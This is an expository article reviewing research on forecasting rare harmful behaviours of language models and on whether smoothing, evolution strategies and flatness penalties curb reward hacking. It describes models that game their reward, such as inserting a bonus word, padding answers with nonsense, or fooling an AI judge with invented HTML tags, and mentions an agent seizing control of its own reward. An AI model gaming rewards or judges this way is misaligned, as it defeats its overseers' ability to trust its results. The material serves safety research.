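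Directed search shows that a failure exists but not how often it will occur. Simulating ordinary use gives probabilities but loses resolution for rare events. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off for tests of language models and proposes a method, RARETRAP, that aims to find extreme failures and estimate their probability. On 12 models, it provoked extreme use of computing resources and estimated how likely such behaviour was under a specified distribution of prompts.

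### Learning from agents that fail more often

Uesato and colleagues had earlier combined the two aims in tests of simulated agents. One agent drove a car on a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid, starting from a random standing posture, and failed if it fell. The hazards were therefore rare starting conditions, and the tests did not perturb the agents' weights.

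The median humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would have required more than 300,000 random tests, more episodes than the agent's entire training. Such rare failures also provide no signal to guide a search, because the only result of each test is success or failure.

Their solution was to train a network on data from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. The network predicted the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They evaluated five agents for each task.

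| Median for the five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes to find a failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Directed episodes to find a failure | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |

On the humanoid task, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

To estimate probabilities too, they tested risky starting conditions more often and gave each failure a correspondingly smaller weight. If they tested a condition 100 times as often as it naturally occurs, a failure there counted as one hundredth of a failure. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as it never assigns a dangerous condition zero risk. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

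The predictor also helped choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never failed, so they had no basis for choosing among those. With the predictor, they selected an agent more than three times as reliable.

Uesato and colleagues say their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the weaker agents. If the predictor underestimates the risk of some condition, the method will rarely test it, and with limited samples the estimated failure rate will often be too low. They suggest running random tests in parallel, so that the method needs at most twice as many tests as random testing alone, but random tests don't help with hazards too rare for them to find.

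### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

Another approach is to measure how close each test comes to failure and extrapolate from the closest calls. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to it shows a specified bad behaviour. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million may both produce no bad answers in a sample, but the probabilities still show which is closer to failure.

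They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and sort the queries by score. In theory, for a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score becomes a straight line at high scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose that, among 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. Continuing this pattern gives about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

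Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To save time, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer in most tests.

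Forecasts from a line fitted to the highest scores were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, and were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. This difference matters at least as much as the average error, because underestimates are more likely to harm developers than overestimates.

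The method also worked on a less hostile test, in which system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys a model) might lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. For questions where no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. The questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, so the model might behave differently in open-ended situations.

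A large deployment can be risky even if each query carries little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related calculation to forecast the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds a chosen risk level. This chance is one minus the nth power of the probability that a single query stays below that level. If no query in the evaluation exceeds the level, counting such queries gives a forecast of zero for any n, but fitting the tail of the risk distribution can still give a nonzero forecast.

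Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation queries come from the same distribution as later queries, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. They tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, because checking forecasts for billions of queries would be too expensive.

### Fitting the tail of a loss

Extrapolation can also be part of training. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) proposed a way to train an agent to limit its worst losses when the sample contains few of them. The method targets the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the mean loss in the worst 1% or 0.1% of cases. In a sample of 2,000 losses, the worst 0.1% is only two losses, so a direct estimate is very erratic.

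Their remedy is to choose a lower threshold, such as one that 5% of losses exceed, and fit a curve to the 100 losses above it. Extreme value theory shows that, for many distributions, the excess y above a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that the excess is greater than y is then

(1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly large losses become rarer. If 5% of losses exceed 10, with s = 2 and ξ = 0.25, the formula predicts that one loss in 1,000 exceeds about 23 and that those losses average about 30.

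The original method had to re-evaluate the objective for every parameter of the policy, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, differentiate the fitted CVaR with respect to all the parameters at once. At each step, the algorithm uses a statistical test to find a threshold above which the Pareto curve is plausible. If there is none, it uses the direct estimate.

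The test case is a simulated trader who has sold an option and must pay if a share now priced at 100 ends above 140 after 63 trading days. The trader buys and sells the share each day to offset this risk, and the hedging error is the loss that remains. The share has about a 2.5% chance of a large upward jump during the period. Two otherwise identical networks were trained to minimise the mean error in the worst 0.1% of cases, one using a direct estimate of that mean and the other using an estimate from a fitted tail.

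| Hedging error | Direct estimate | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |

The extreme paths were 3,000 simulations in which the option payment was among the largest 0.1%. The advantage persisted when training used between 50,000 and 400,000 paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that this advantage does not imply an equal reduction in risk under ordinary market conditions.

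The size of the gain also needs confirmation, because the results from the special test and the ordinary paths are hard to reconcile. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should have been as extreme as those in the special test, and the directly trained network should have had errors above 49.22 on around five of these. Its largest error on any ordinary path was 50.09. A maximum that low would occur only about once in 100 tests of this size.

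The fitted curve is reliable only if moderate losses arise in much the same way as extreme ones. In the simulation, the same kind of jump produces both, so losses above the threshold contain information about even larger ones.

### Pits without a warning slope

These methods have nothing to extrapolate from when a pit is isolated. Suppose that one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful answer, and that the phrase has no effect on the model's responses to other queries. An evaluation of 1,000 queries misses the phrase 98% of the time, and the ten highest scores then give no evidence of it. A deployment with 90,000 queries has an 83% chance of including at least one query that contains it.

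In the running landscape, fitting the tail would draw attention to the wrong place. At σ = 1, the lowest rewards in a batch that misses the pit come from perturbations that went two or three units down the side of the hill. Those rewards are all above zero, and a curve fitted to them would not predict the reward of −44 at the centre. Testing weaker versions of the system would help find the pit only if their pits were wider and in the same place.

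Directed search also fails here because, more than about 0.05 units from the pit's centre, the steepest way down leads away from the pit, along the side of the hill. Random noise works better in one dimension, where it finds a negative reward about once in 61 draws. In ten dimensions, the pit occupies too little volume for random draws to hit, and there is still no slope for a directed search to follow into it.

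Multilevel splitting, a standard method for estimating tiny probabilities, has the same limitation. It replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. It finds the draws that score above a first level, generates similar draws, finds those above a higher level, and so on. Thirty levels, each passed by half the draws, correspond to a probability of about one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often small language models produce a particular rare word or word fragment, at probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It applies the method to the model's internal activations because searches over input text often find no example and return an estimate of zero. The method needs a score that changes gradually as draws approach the rare event. If the score stays ordinary right up to the edge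 of the catastrophic region, there are no intermediate levels to use.

A limit on how steep the reward can be would allow firm conclusions, but only with many tests. If no slope in the running example's landscape can exceed that of the pit's sides, about 3,000, a test that returns a reward of 6 rules out negative rewards within 0.002 units of the tested point. Ruling out negative rewards along one unit of the line takes 250 such tests, and doing so throughout a unit cube in ten dimensions takes more than 10²⁴.

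Another option is to change the system so that warning signs precede its failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning agents so that a score of how close they come to failure on a small set of tasks forecasts their worst result on a larger set. During training, the procedure repeatedly splits the tasks at random into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment. This could make known kinds of failure easier to predict, but a hazard absent from both sets has no effect on the training.

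## Does smoothing remove exploits without hiding dangers?

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, and a reward learned from human preferences, as in RLHF, only approximates it. An exploit is a behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted, and researchers call it reward hacking when training leads to one. Some researchers hope that smoothing prevents this. If exploits are narrow spikes in the reward, the average around them is low, so an optimiser that climbs f_σ should miss them and settle on a broad solution that does what the designer wanted.

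Suppose the peak at x = 10 in the running landscape is an exploit, worth nothing to the designer. An optimiser of the raw objective would choose it for its reward of 10. At σ = 1, an optimiser of the smoothed objective would choose the hill instead, which is better for the designer. The same choice was a loss when the peak was a real solution. The optimiser chooses the hill in both cases because the landscape and noise are the same and the calculation doesn't include the peak's true worth.

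### The symmetry objection

Write the reward as f = v + e, where v is the true value of each point and e is the error in the reward. An exploit is a spike in e. A precise good solution is a peak in v, and a catastrophe is a pit in v. The objection has four steps:

1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so f_σ = v_σ + e_σ.
2. By the shrinkage formula, the fraction of its height that a bump keeps depends only on its width, σ and the number of dimensions. Peaks and pits shrink alike, and so do true and false features.
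3. Some catastrophes and some good solutions are as narrow as the exploits.
4. Any σ that flattens the exploits therefore also flattens those catastrophes and good solutions.

In one dimension, smoothing with σ = 0.2 removes 95% of the height of an exploit of width 0.01 and leaves a hazard of width 2 almost untouched. But if the hazard is also 0.01 wide, it loses 95% of its depth too. Using smoothing as a safety filter therefore assumes that exploits are narrower than the hazards and good solutions it should preserve. Mathematics alone can't establish whether catastrophes and good solutions that narrow exist.

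A defender can reply that smoothing replaces a systematic failure with an occasional one when pits are rare. Optimisers climb towards high points, so an unsmoothed search that gets near a spike ends up on it. A smoothed search that overlooks a pit ends up in it only if the pit lies where the search stops. If pits cover 1% of a good region and the search stops at a random place there, it has a 1% chance of ending in a pit.

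This is a reasonable defence if pits are rare, the noise is absent in deployment and a small chance of disaster is acceptable. It fails if a pit lies at the centre of a good region, as on the hilltop in the running example. It is weaker if the noise remains in deployment, because any later draw can land the system in a pit.

Smoothing also spreads false reward out instead of deleting it. At σ = 1, an isolated spike of width 0.01 still beats the hill if it is taller than about 537. A reward that adds a point for every repetition of some word has no upper limit, so it could produce such a spike. Clipping the rewards at both ends would prevent this but also limit the depth of every pit.

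### Are exploits narrow?

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues intuitively that a small change in behaviour that greatly raises the reward has probably exploited an error. Good writing, for example, depends on a complicated pattern of word choices, so using a few particular words more often should not improve it dramatically. In the comments, the post's author describes an agent that can seize control of its own reward by taking five exact actions in a row, but earns far less if it gets only four right.

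Another commenter replies that this depends on the agent's abilities. A pilot who takes ten seconds to react has to land precisely on an aircraft carrier, because there is no time to correct a mistake at the end, while one who reacts in a tenth of a second can make many mistakes and still land. An exploit can likewise tolerate more errors if the agent corrects them as it goes, like the closed-loop robot with its peg. According to a further comment, real problems sometimes need complicated, unreliable plans, while there may be a simple, reliable plan for seizing the reward. Penalising fragile plans might then produce an agent that seizes the reward and has backup plans for doing so.

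These arguments concern sequences of actions, but evolution strategies add noise to a network's weights. A network might write a bonus word whenever that word's internal score is the highest. Training can raise this score until weight noise almost never changes the outcome, as with the stored encryption key. A broad region of weights then produces the exact output the exploit needs. Bad behaviour can also be the more stable option. In the models that Soligo and colleagues trained on bad medical advice, general misalignment tolerated more noise than misbehaviour confined to medicine.

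*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* also reports an experiment with small GPT-2 models. The reward measured how positive a text sounded, usually between −0.5 and 0.5, but jumped to 1 if the text contained the word "Nietzsche". The modified training compares the model's most probable next token with a randomly sampled one, and makes the probable token less likely if its advantage is disproportionately large. With 50 models per method, the bonus word appeared in 85% of texts after standard training and 26% after the modified training. Scores without the bonus did not differ significantly. One commenter objects that the test suits the method unusually well, because the exploit was a single token and the method penalises single tokens.

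In a second test, the author moved the weights of ten trained models along the direction in which the objective curved most. Close to the trained weights, the objective looked similar for hacking and honest models, but further out, the hacking models appeared to sit on much larger peaks. When the author moved only the last layer's weights, the hacking models' objective fell steeply in one direction.

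This is one of the few direct examinations of the landscape around an exploit, but steepness depends on both height and width. The reward in this test added a point for every repetition of the bonus word, so the hacking models were on much taller peaks. A peak ten times as tall is ten times as steep at the same width, yet smoothing removes the same fraction of each peak's height. Determining whether exploits are narrow requires measuring the fraction of the reward that a perturbation removes.

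### Evolution strategies and short answers

Qiu, Gan and colleagues raised hopes for smoothing with an experiment in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026). They fine-tuned all the weights of language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using a simplified version of Salimans and colleagues' algorithm with about 30 perturbed copies per update. On Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, this method beat every reinforcement learning baseline on all seven models compared. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reached 66.8%, against 57.5% for the best baseline.

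To study reward hacking, they trained the same model to give short answers. The reward was

−|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

with lengths in characters. Correctness earned nothing, so a string of meaningless symbols of the right length received full marks. Training used only two prompts, one of them "Solve: 3 + 5 =". The test used eight others, such as a question about the capital of France, with 20 sampled answers to each.

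The researchers compared evolution strategies with GRPO, which they ran with and without a penalty, weighted by β, on the KL divergence from the original model. Evolution strategies had no such penalty. The table shows averages and standard deviations over four runs of 1,000 updates. It leaves out the scores of models that hacked the reward, so the first two rows describe only the runs without reward hacking.

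| Training | Reward | KL divergence from the original | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | None |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | None |
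| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | None |

An average reward of 1 means every answer has the ideal length, and each 0.01 below 1 corresponds to an average error of 20 characters. Even at the best average reward, answers miss the ideal length by about 160 characters on average. Most answers were near the ideal, so a minority of long ones probably accounts for much of this error.

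Evolution strategies produced short answers more consistently than GRPO, stayed closer to the original model and did not need a penalty to avoid nonsense. GRPO needed only a fairly weak penalty to avoid nonsense, but Qiu and colleagues point out that finding the right strength takes a search. The abstract of *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, which the machine learning conference ICML accepted in 2026, lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the method's advantages.

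Their main explanation is that evolution strategies optimise a distribution of solutions, whereas reinforcement learning optimises a single one. They argue that a single hacked solution is not usually surrounded by good solutions. However, GRPO also optimises an average, taken over sampled answers instead of perturbed weights, so the relevant difference is whether the noise is in the answers or the weights.

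The experiment does not test this explanation well. For the prompt "3 + 5 =", the answer "8" and a meaningless symbol earn exactly the same reward, so the exploit is not a spike above the honest solution. The result shows which of two equally rewarded solutions each method tends to reach, but not whether averaging can defeat an exploit that earns a higher reward than the honest solution.

The two methods also choose tokens differently. GRPO samples every token of an answer at random, which gives it many chances to produce a nonsense symbol that earns reward. In the evolution strategy, each perturbed copy of the model always writes its most probable token. Qiu and colleagues offer this as another reason for the evolution strategy's lower rate of hacking, and it would apply even if exploits were broad in weight space.

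If smoothing prevents hacking, hacking should appear as σ shrinks. Qiu and colleagues tried σ = 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015 and reported no hacking at any of them, but they also changed the step size in proportion to σ. They acknowledge that there is still no direct evidence for their wider hypothesis that weight noise helps by smoothing a jagged reward landscape.

Chen and colleagues found that mathematics and general knowledge stayed intact in the same Qwen model at noise levels up to 0.0015, and none of these three levels exceeded that. An exploit as robust as those abilities would probably have survived all three.

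### One very high reward among the samples

*Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a LessWrong post about the paper's September 2025 version, mentions a couple of hacked answers from evolution strategies too. The paper's February 2026 version reports none. In the post's comments, a sceptic accepts that a large σ favours wide basins but doubts that this reduces reward hacking in general. People identify an exploit by comparing the reward with what they intended. Nothing in the reward function marks an answer as an exploit, so there is no obvious reason for all exploits to share a geometric property such as sensitivity to noise.

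Another comment gives an example with 1,000 perturbed copies of the model, of which one hacks the reward and earns 100 while the rest earn 1. The update then moves the model mostly towards the copy that hacks, which should make hacking more likely in the next batch.

With plain rewards, a hacked copy's pull on the model grows with the size of its false reward. Qiu and colleagues limit this pull by standardising the rewards in each batch, which caps the weight of a single hacked copy among 30 at about 5.4. For Countdown, they used σ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.0005, so a hacked copy with that weight moves the model about 9% of the way towards it.

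The outcome depends on the exploit's shape. Suppose the exploit lies beyond a flat boundary 2σ away. Each copy has a 2.3% chance of crossing the boundary, so about half of all batches contain a hacked copy. One update towards such a copy raises the chance to about 3.7%, which makes further updates in that direction more likely. If the exploit were instead a small ball in a space of billions of dimensions, random copies would almost never hit it, and after a hit the next batch would miss it again. The objection therefore applies to exploits that are broad in nearly every direction, which smoothing would not flatten anyway.

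Evolution strategies can also climb narrow peaks. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* reports training runs in which the model kept improving even though every perturbed copy scored worse than the current model. In high dimensions all perturbations have nearly the same length, so curvature that is equal in all directions lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Subtracting the batch mean removes this shared drop and leaves the differences between directions, which still point uphill. The same mechanism would help a search that was already partway up an exploit's peak to reach the top.

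That study also measured how noise affects good solutions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, and at several stages they scored 300 perturbed copies at each of several noise levels. Before training, noise made the rewards more variable but hardly changed their mean. After 100 updates, rewards clearly fell as noise increased. After 500, copies perturbed at the training noise level of 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model on Sudoku. These models had learned to solve the puzzles honestly, yet their solutions had become sensitive to the noise used in training, so sensitivity to noise does not identify an exploit.

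### Damage that the reward does not measure

A reward for one task doesn't penalize damage to other abilities, even when it is averaged over perturbations. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with evolution strategies and with GRPO, and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most sensible continuation of a short text.

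With evolution strategies, Countdown performance had nearly reached its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from the original model as GRPO had. GRPO left roughly 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution strategies changed most of them.

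Random drift could explain much of this. With 30 copies per update and a step size of 0.0005, each update adds noise of about 0.00009 to every weight, even in directions that do not affect the reward. Over 500 independent updates, this noise accumulates to about 0.002 per weight, twice the σ used to explore. It also exceeds the 0.0015 at which Chen and colleagues still found general knowledge intact in a larger Qwen model. Smoothing does not counteract the drift, because the reward is flat in those directions.

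*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds a smaller difference. Across four models, evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. The paper suggests that some of this movement has little effect on the reward, but that movement could still affect other abilities.

Abdi and colleagues tested only one older ability and one population size, and they note that more copies would reduce the randomness. Their result may therefore reflect small populations more than smoothing. It still shows that the low KL divergence Qiu and colleagues measured on eight simple prompts in the short-answer experiment is weak evidence that a model keeps its other abilities. The two groups also disagree about performance. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons by Abdi and colleagues, usually by a few percentage points.

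### Flattening the reward model

The hope has a firmer basis when the smoothing targets errors in a learned reward directly. TD3, a 2018 reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, did this with a learned value function Q. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick overestimated ones. TD3 therefore adds clipped Gaussian noise to the next action when it computes the value that Q should learn:

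r + γQ(s′, π(s′) + noise)

Here π(s′) is the policy's action in the next situation, and γ discounts later rewards. (TD3 also takes the lower of two estimates of Q.) This technique, called target-policy smoothing, reduces the influence of a narrow false peak in Q. It relies on similar actions having similar values, so it also undervalues an action that works only when performed exactly.

Kim and Sim's CVPR 2026 paper, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, applies a related idea to image generators. These models learn to maximise a reward network's prediction of how much people will like an image. Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give the wrong label. A generator can likewise learn small patterns that raise the predicted score without improving the image.

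Instead of a Gaussian average, their method, RSA-FT, uses the worst reward within a distance ρ of the image x:

min r(x + δ), over all δ shorter than ρ

To approximate this minimum, they take one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. They do the same with the generator's weights, then train on the reward of the image after both changes. The reward network stays the same.

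The first experiment tested whether steep rewards go with bad images. It measured how far the reward fell within the distance ρ during fine-tuning of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. This drop had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, two other networks that predict human preferences. The measurements were taken over the course of training, so part of the correlation could arise because all these quantities change over time.

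They then added RSA-FT to existing training methods. The table shows results for two of these methods on a standard set of prompts. The training reward was HPSv2, so the PickScore and ImageReward columns are better evidence of real improvement than the HPSv2 column.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
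| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp alone raised HPSv2.1 but lowered PickScore, a sign of mild reward hacking. With RSA-FT, all three scores rose. RSA-FT raised HPSv2.1, the training score, by 7 points with AlignProp, whereas a method that only removed false reward would probably lower that score or leave it unchanged. RSA-FT therefore seems to make the optimisation work better, which could account for some of the gains on the other scores. In a study of 17 people, participants preferred the RSA-FT images in 57% to 68% of comparisons. Kim and Sim regard this only as supporting evidence because the study was too small for firm conclusions.

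Smoothing methods suit images because we have an independent reason to expect the true value to be smooth. If two images look the same to people, people should like them equally, so a large difference in predicted reward must be an error. We can't expect the same smoothness in text, where adding the word "not" to medical instructions or moving a decimal point in a dose can make good advice disastrous.

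*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit: when two answers lie within a distance δ of each other, their true rewards differ by at most Lδ, for some constant L. If the learned reward differs by more than that, it must be wrong about at least one of them. The paper's theorem uses this to put a lower bound on the reward model's error, which grows with the chance that the policy produces such pairs. But the assumption limits how steeply the true reward can change, so it rules out sharp pits and precise solutions. The symmetry objection therefore applies only where the assumption fails, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

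The training method subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the reward. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, so the penalty acts on the steep slopes that lead there. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to solve school mathematics problems while another small language model judged its answers. The table gives the true accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
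| Judge's score only | 1.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 55.5% |
| With the gradient penalty | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, models in these experiments fooled the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. In a run with a smaller model, the gradient grew as the hacking began. This is good evidence that some exploits lie in steep regions. In a separate summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues tried 32 random perturbations of the weights at each stage of training and recorded the largest drop in reward. This drop shrank as the gradient and the reward model's error did. As in the GPT-2 experiment, the absolute drop depends on a peak's height as well as its width.

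They also warn that their method could cause reward hacking if it favours a broad but wrong maximum, though they did not see this happen. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses flatness for a different purpose. It combines a worst-case penalty on the weights with automatically checked answers, and studies the effect on reasoning.

### Measuring the widths

The effect of smoothing depends on the widths of both exploits and hazards, compared with σ:

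| | Broad hazards | Narrow hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow exploits | Exploits fade, hazards still lower the objective | Exploits and hazards both fade |
| Broad exploits | Exploits and hazards both keep their effect | Exploits keep their appeal, hazards fade |

Smoothing works as a safety filter only if exploits are narrow, hazards are broad, and good solutions are broad enough to survive. If exploits are broad and hazards are narrow, smoothing makes matters worse, because it weakens the penalty for hazards and leaves the false reward in place.

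The sceptic on LessWrong suggested plotting reward against the amount of noise added around reward-hacking solutions. A full test would plot the same curve around known exploits, known good solutions and known failures, adding noise in the same space as training does. For each, it would measure the σ at which an exploit loses half of its false reward, a good solution loses half of its advantage, or half of the perturbed copies of a failure no longer fail. Using fractions prevents a tall peak from looking narrow just because it is steep. All the models should start from the same original model and have weights of similar size, since rescaling the weights can change a width without changing behaviour.

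If exploits lost half their false reward at σ = 0.0003, for example, while good solutions and failures lasted until σ = 0.003, training at σ = 0.001 could separate the exploits from the other two. If the curves overlapped, no value of σ would separate them. A second experiment could vary σ during training, with the step size fixed, and check whether hacking becomes rarer once σ exceeds the measured width of the exploits. Existing measurements cover good solutions under random noise and a few exploits, but they use different models, tasks and kinds of perturbation, so the curves cannot yet be compared directly.

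Even a complete set of curves would probably make hazards look broader than they are. Testers find broad failures more easily than narrow ones, so the known failures are not a fair sample. A wide gap between the curves would support using smoothing against hazards about as broad as those already found, but it would provide little evidence about hazards that no test has found.

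## Averages that weigh peaks and pits differently

The plain mean shrinks a peak and a pit of equal width by the same fraction because it weights every perturbation equally. Other averages of the same draws give more weight to the best or the worst of them, so they can preserve a narrow peak and discount a pit, or the reverse, but each fails in its own way.

### The entropic average

The entropic average has one adjustable number, λ:

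(1/λ) log E[exp(λ f(x + σε))]

The exponential stretches differences between rewards before averaging, and the logarithm converts the average back into units of reward. Suppose a point gives rewards of 0 and 10 with equal probability. The mean reward is 5, but the entropic average is 9.31 at λ = 1 and 0.69 at λ = −1.

Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2024), in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, apply this average to the loss of a network with perturbed weights. (Because they minimise, their positive values correspond to negative λ here.) They show that at λ = 0 it becomes the plain mean, and that for small λ it is approximately

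mean + (λ/2) · variance

Whether λ is small enough for the approximation depends on the size of the rewards. At the hilltop of the running landscape with σ = 1, the mean is 4.87 and the variance is about 17. For λ = −0.1 the approximation gives 4.0, while the true value is 0.19. The approximation is poor because the pit is 50 deep, which makes the exponent there 5.

When λ is very large, whether positive or negative, the result depends on the kind of noise. Li and colleagues confine the perturbations to a ball of radius ρ, so the average approaches the best or worst value inside that ball. Gaussian noise can reach any point, however improbably, so as λ falls towards minus infinity, the Gaussian average approaches −44 at every x and no longer ranks any point above another.

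The logarithm preserves order, so maximising the entropic average means maximising the plain mean of exp(λf) when λ is positive and minimising it when λ is negative. The entropic average is therefore ordinary smoothing applied to a rescaled reward. At λ = −1, a draw worth −44 contributes exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, times as much to the mean as a draw worth 6.

### Tail means and worst cases

CVaR, as before, averages only the worst stated fraction of draws. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, gives a form that suits optimisation. For a random reward R and a fraction τ,

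CVaR = max over b of ( b − E[max(b − R, 0)] / τ )

The best b is the cutoff that a fraction τ of the draws fall below. At the hilltop with τ = 1%, the cutoff is −16.8, and the draws below it average −33.5. The formula replaces a tail mean with an ordinary average, so an algorithm can adjust b and the solution together.

Worst-case optimisation ignores probability altogether and maximises the lowest reward within a distance ρ, as Kim and Sim's method for image generators does.

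The table compares these objectives on the running landscape. The last two columns show where a perfect optimiser would stop and what it would score there without noise.

| Objective (σ = 1) | Value at the hilltop | Value at the peak | Best point | Raw reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.87 | 0.995 | In the pit | −44 |
| Entropic, λ = 1 | 5.53 | 6.59 | The peak | 10 |
| Entropic, λ = −0.1 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 2.0 units from the pit | 3.6 |
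| Entropic, λ = −1 | −37.4 | 0.20 | The peak | 10 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | −33.5 | 0 | 4.1 units from the pit | 0.7 |
| Worst within distance 1 | −44 | 0 | 1.03 units from the pit | 5.3 |

The narrow peak scores higher than the hill at λ = 1, and at any λ above about 0.71, which solves the problem of the missed optimum in one dimension. In ten dimensions λ has to be about 8, and even with the noise centred on the peak, only about one draw in 40 trillion lands within one width of the top. An exact average would still be higher at the peak, but an average estimated from samples would miss it.

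If the peak is an exploit, λ = 1 selects it. The pit also has little effect at λ = 1, lowering the hilltop's value by only 0.04. Making the pit a hundred times deeper would lower the value by only another 0.02, because exp(−44) is already practically zero.

At λ = −1, the pit lowers the objective across the whole hill. The objective falls to −37.4 at a point 0.1 units from the pit's centre, although that point is safe without noise and has a raw reward of 5.99. The pit's effect fades only about nine units away, where the hill no longer adds any reward. The objective is then highest at the narrow peak, at 0.20, because the points around the peak are harmless. If the peak is an exploit, maximizing this very cautious objective therefore also leads to the exploit.

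With a milder λ of −0.1, the optimizer does better, stopping 2 units from the pit and still earning 3.6. But if the pit were ten times deeper, the optimizer would abandon the hill at this setting too. The right λ depends on the depth of a hazard that the designer may not know about, and on the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten.

### Milder ways to be cautious

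The expectile reacts less strongly to extreme outcomes than the entropic average does. It is the value k at which gains above k balance shortfalls below it, after one side is multiplied by a fixed weight. If shortfalls count nine times as much as gains, the hilltop has an expectile of 1.6. As a pit deepens, the expectile falls roughly in proportion to the depth, while the pit's weight in the entropic average grows exponentially.

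*Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (Patel, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with a chain of decisions. One action has an average cost of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other has an average cost of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. With two decisions left, the steadier action is better once costs above the expectile count about 3.3 times as much as costs below it.

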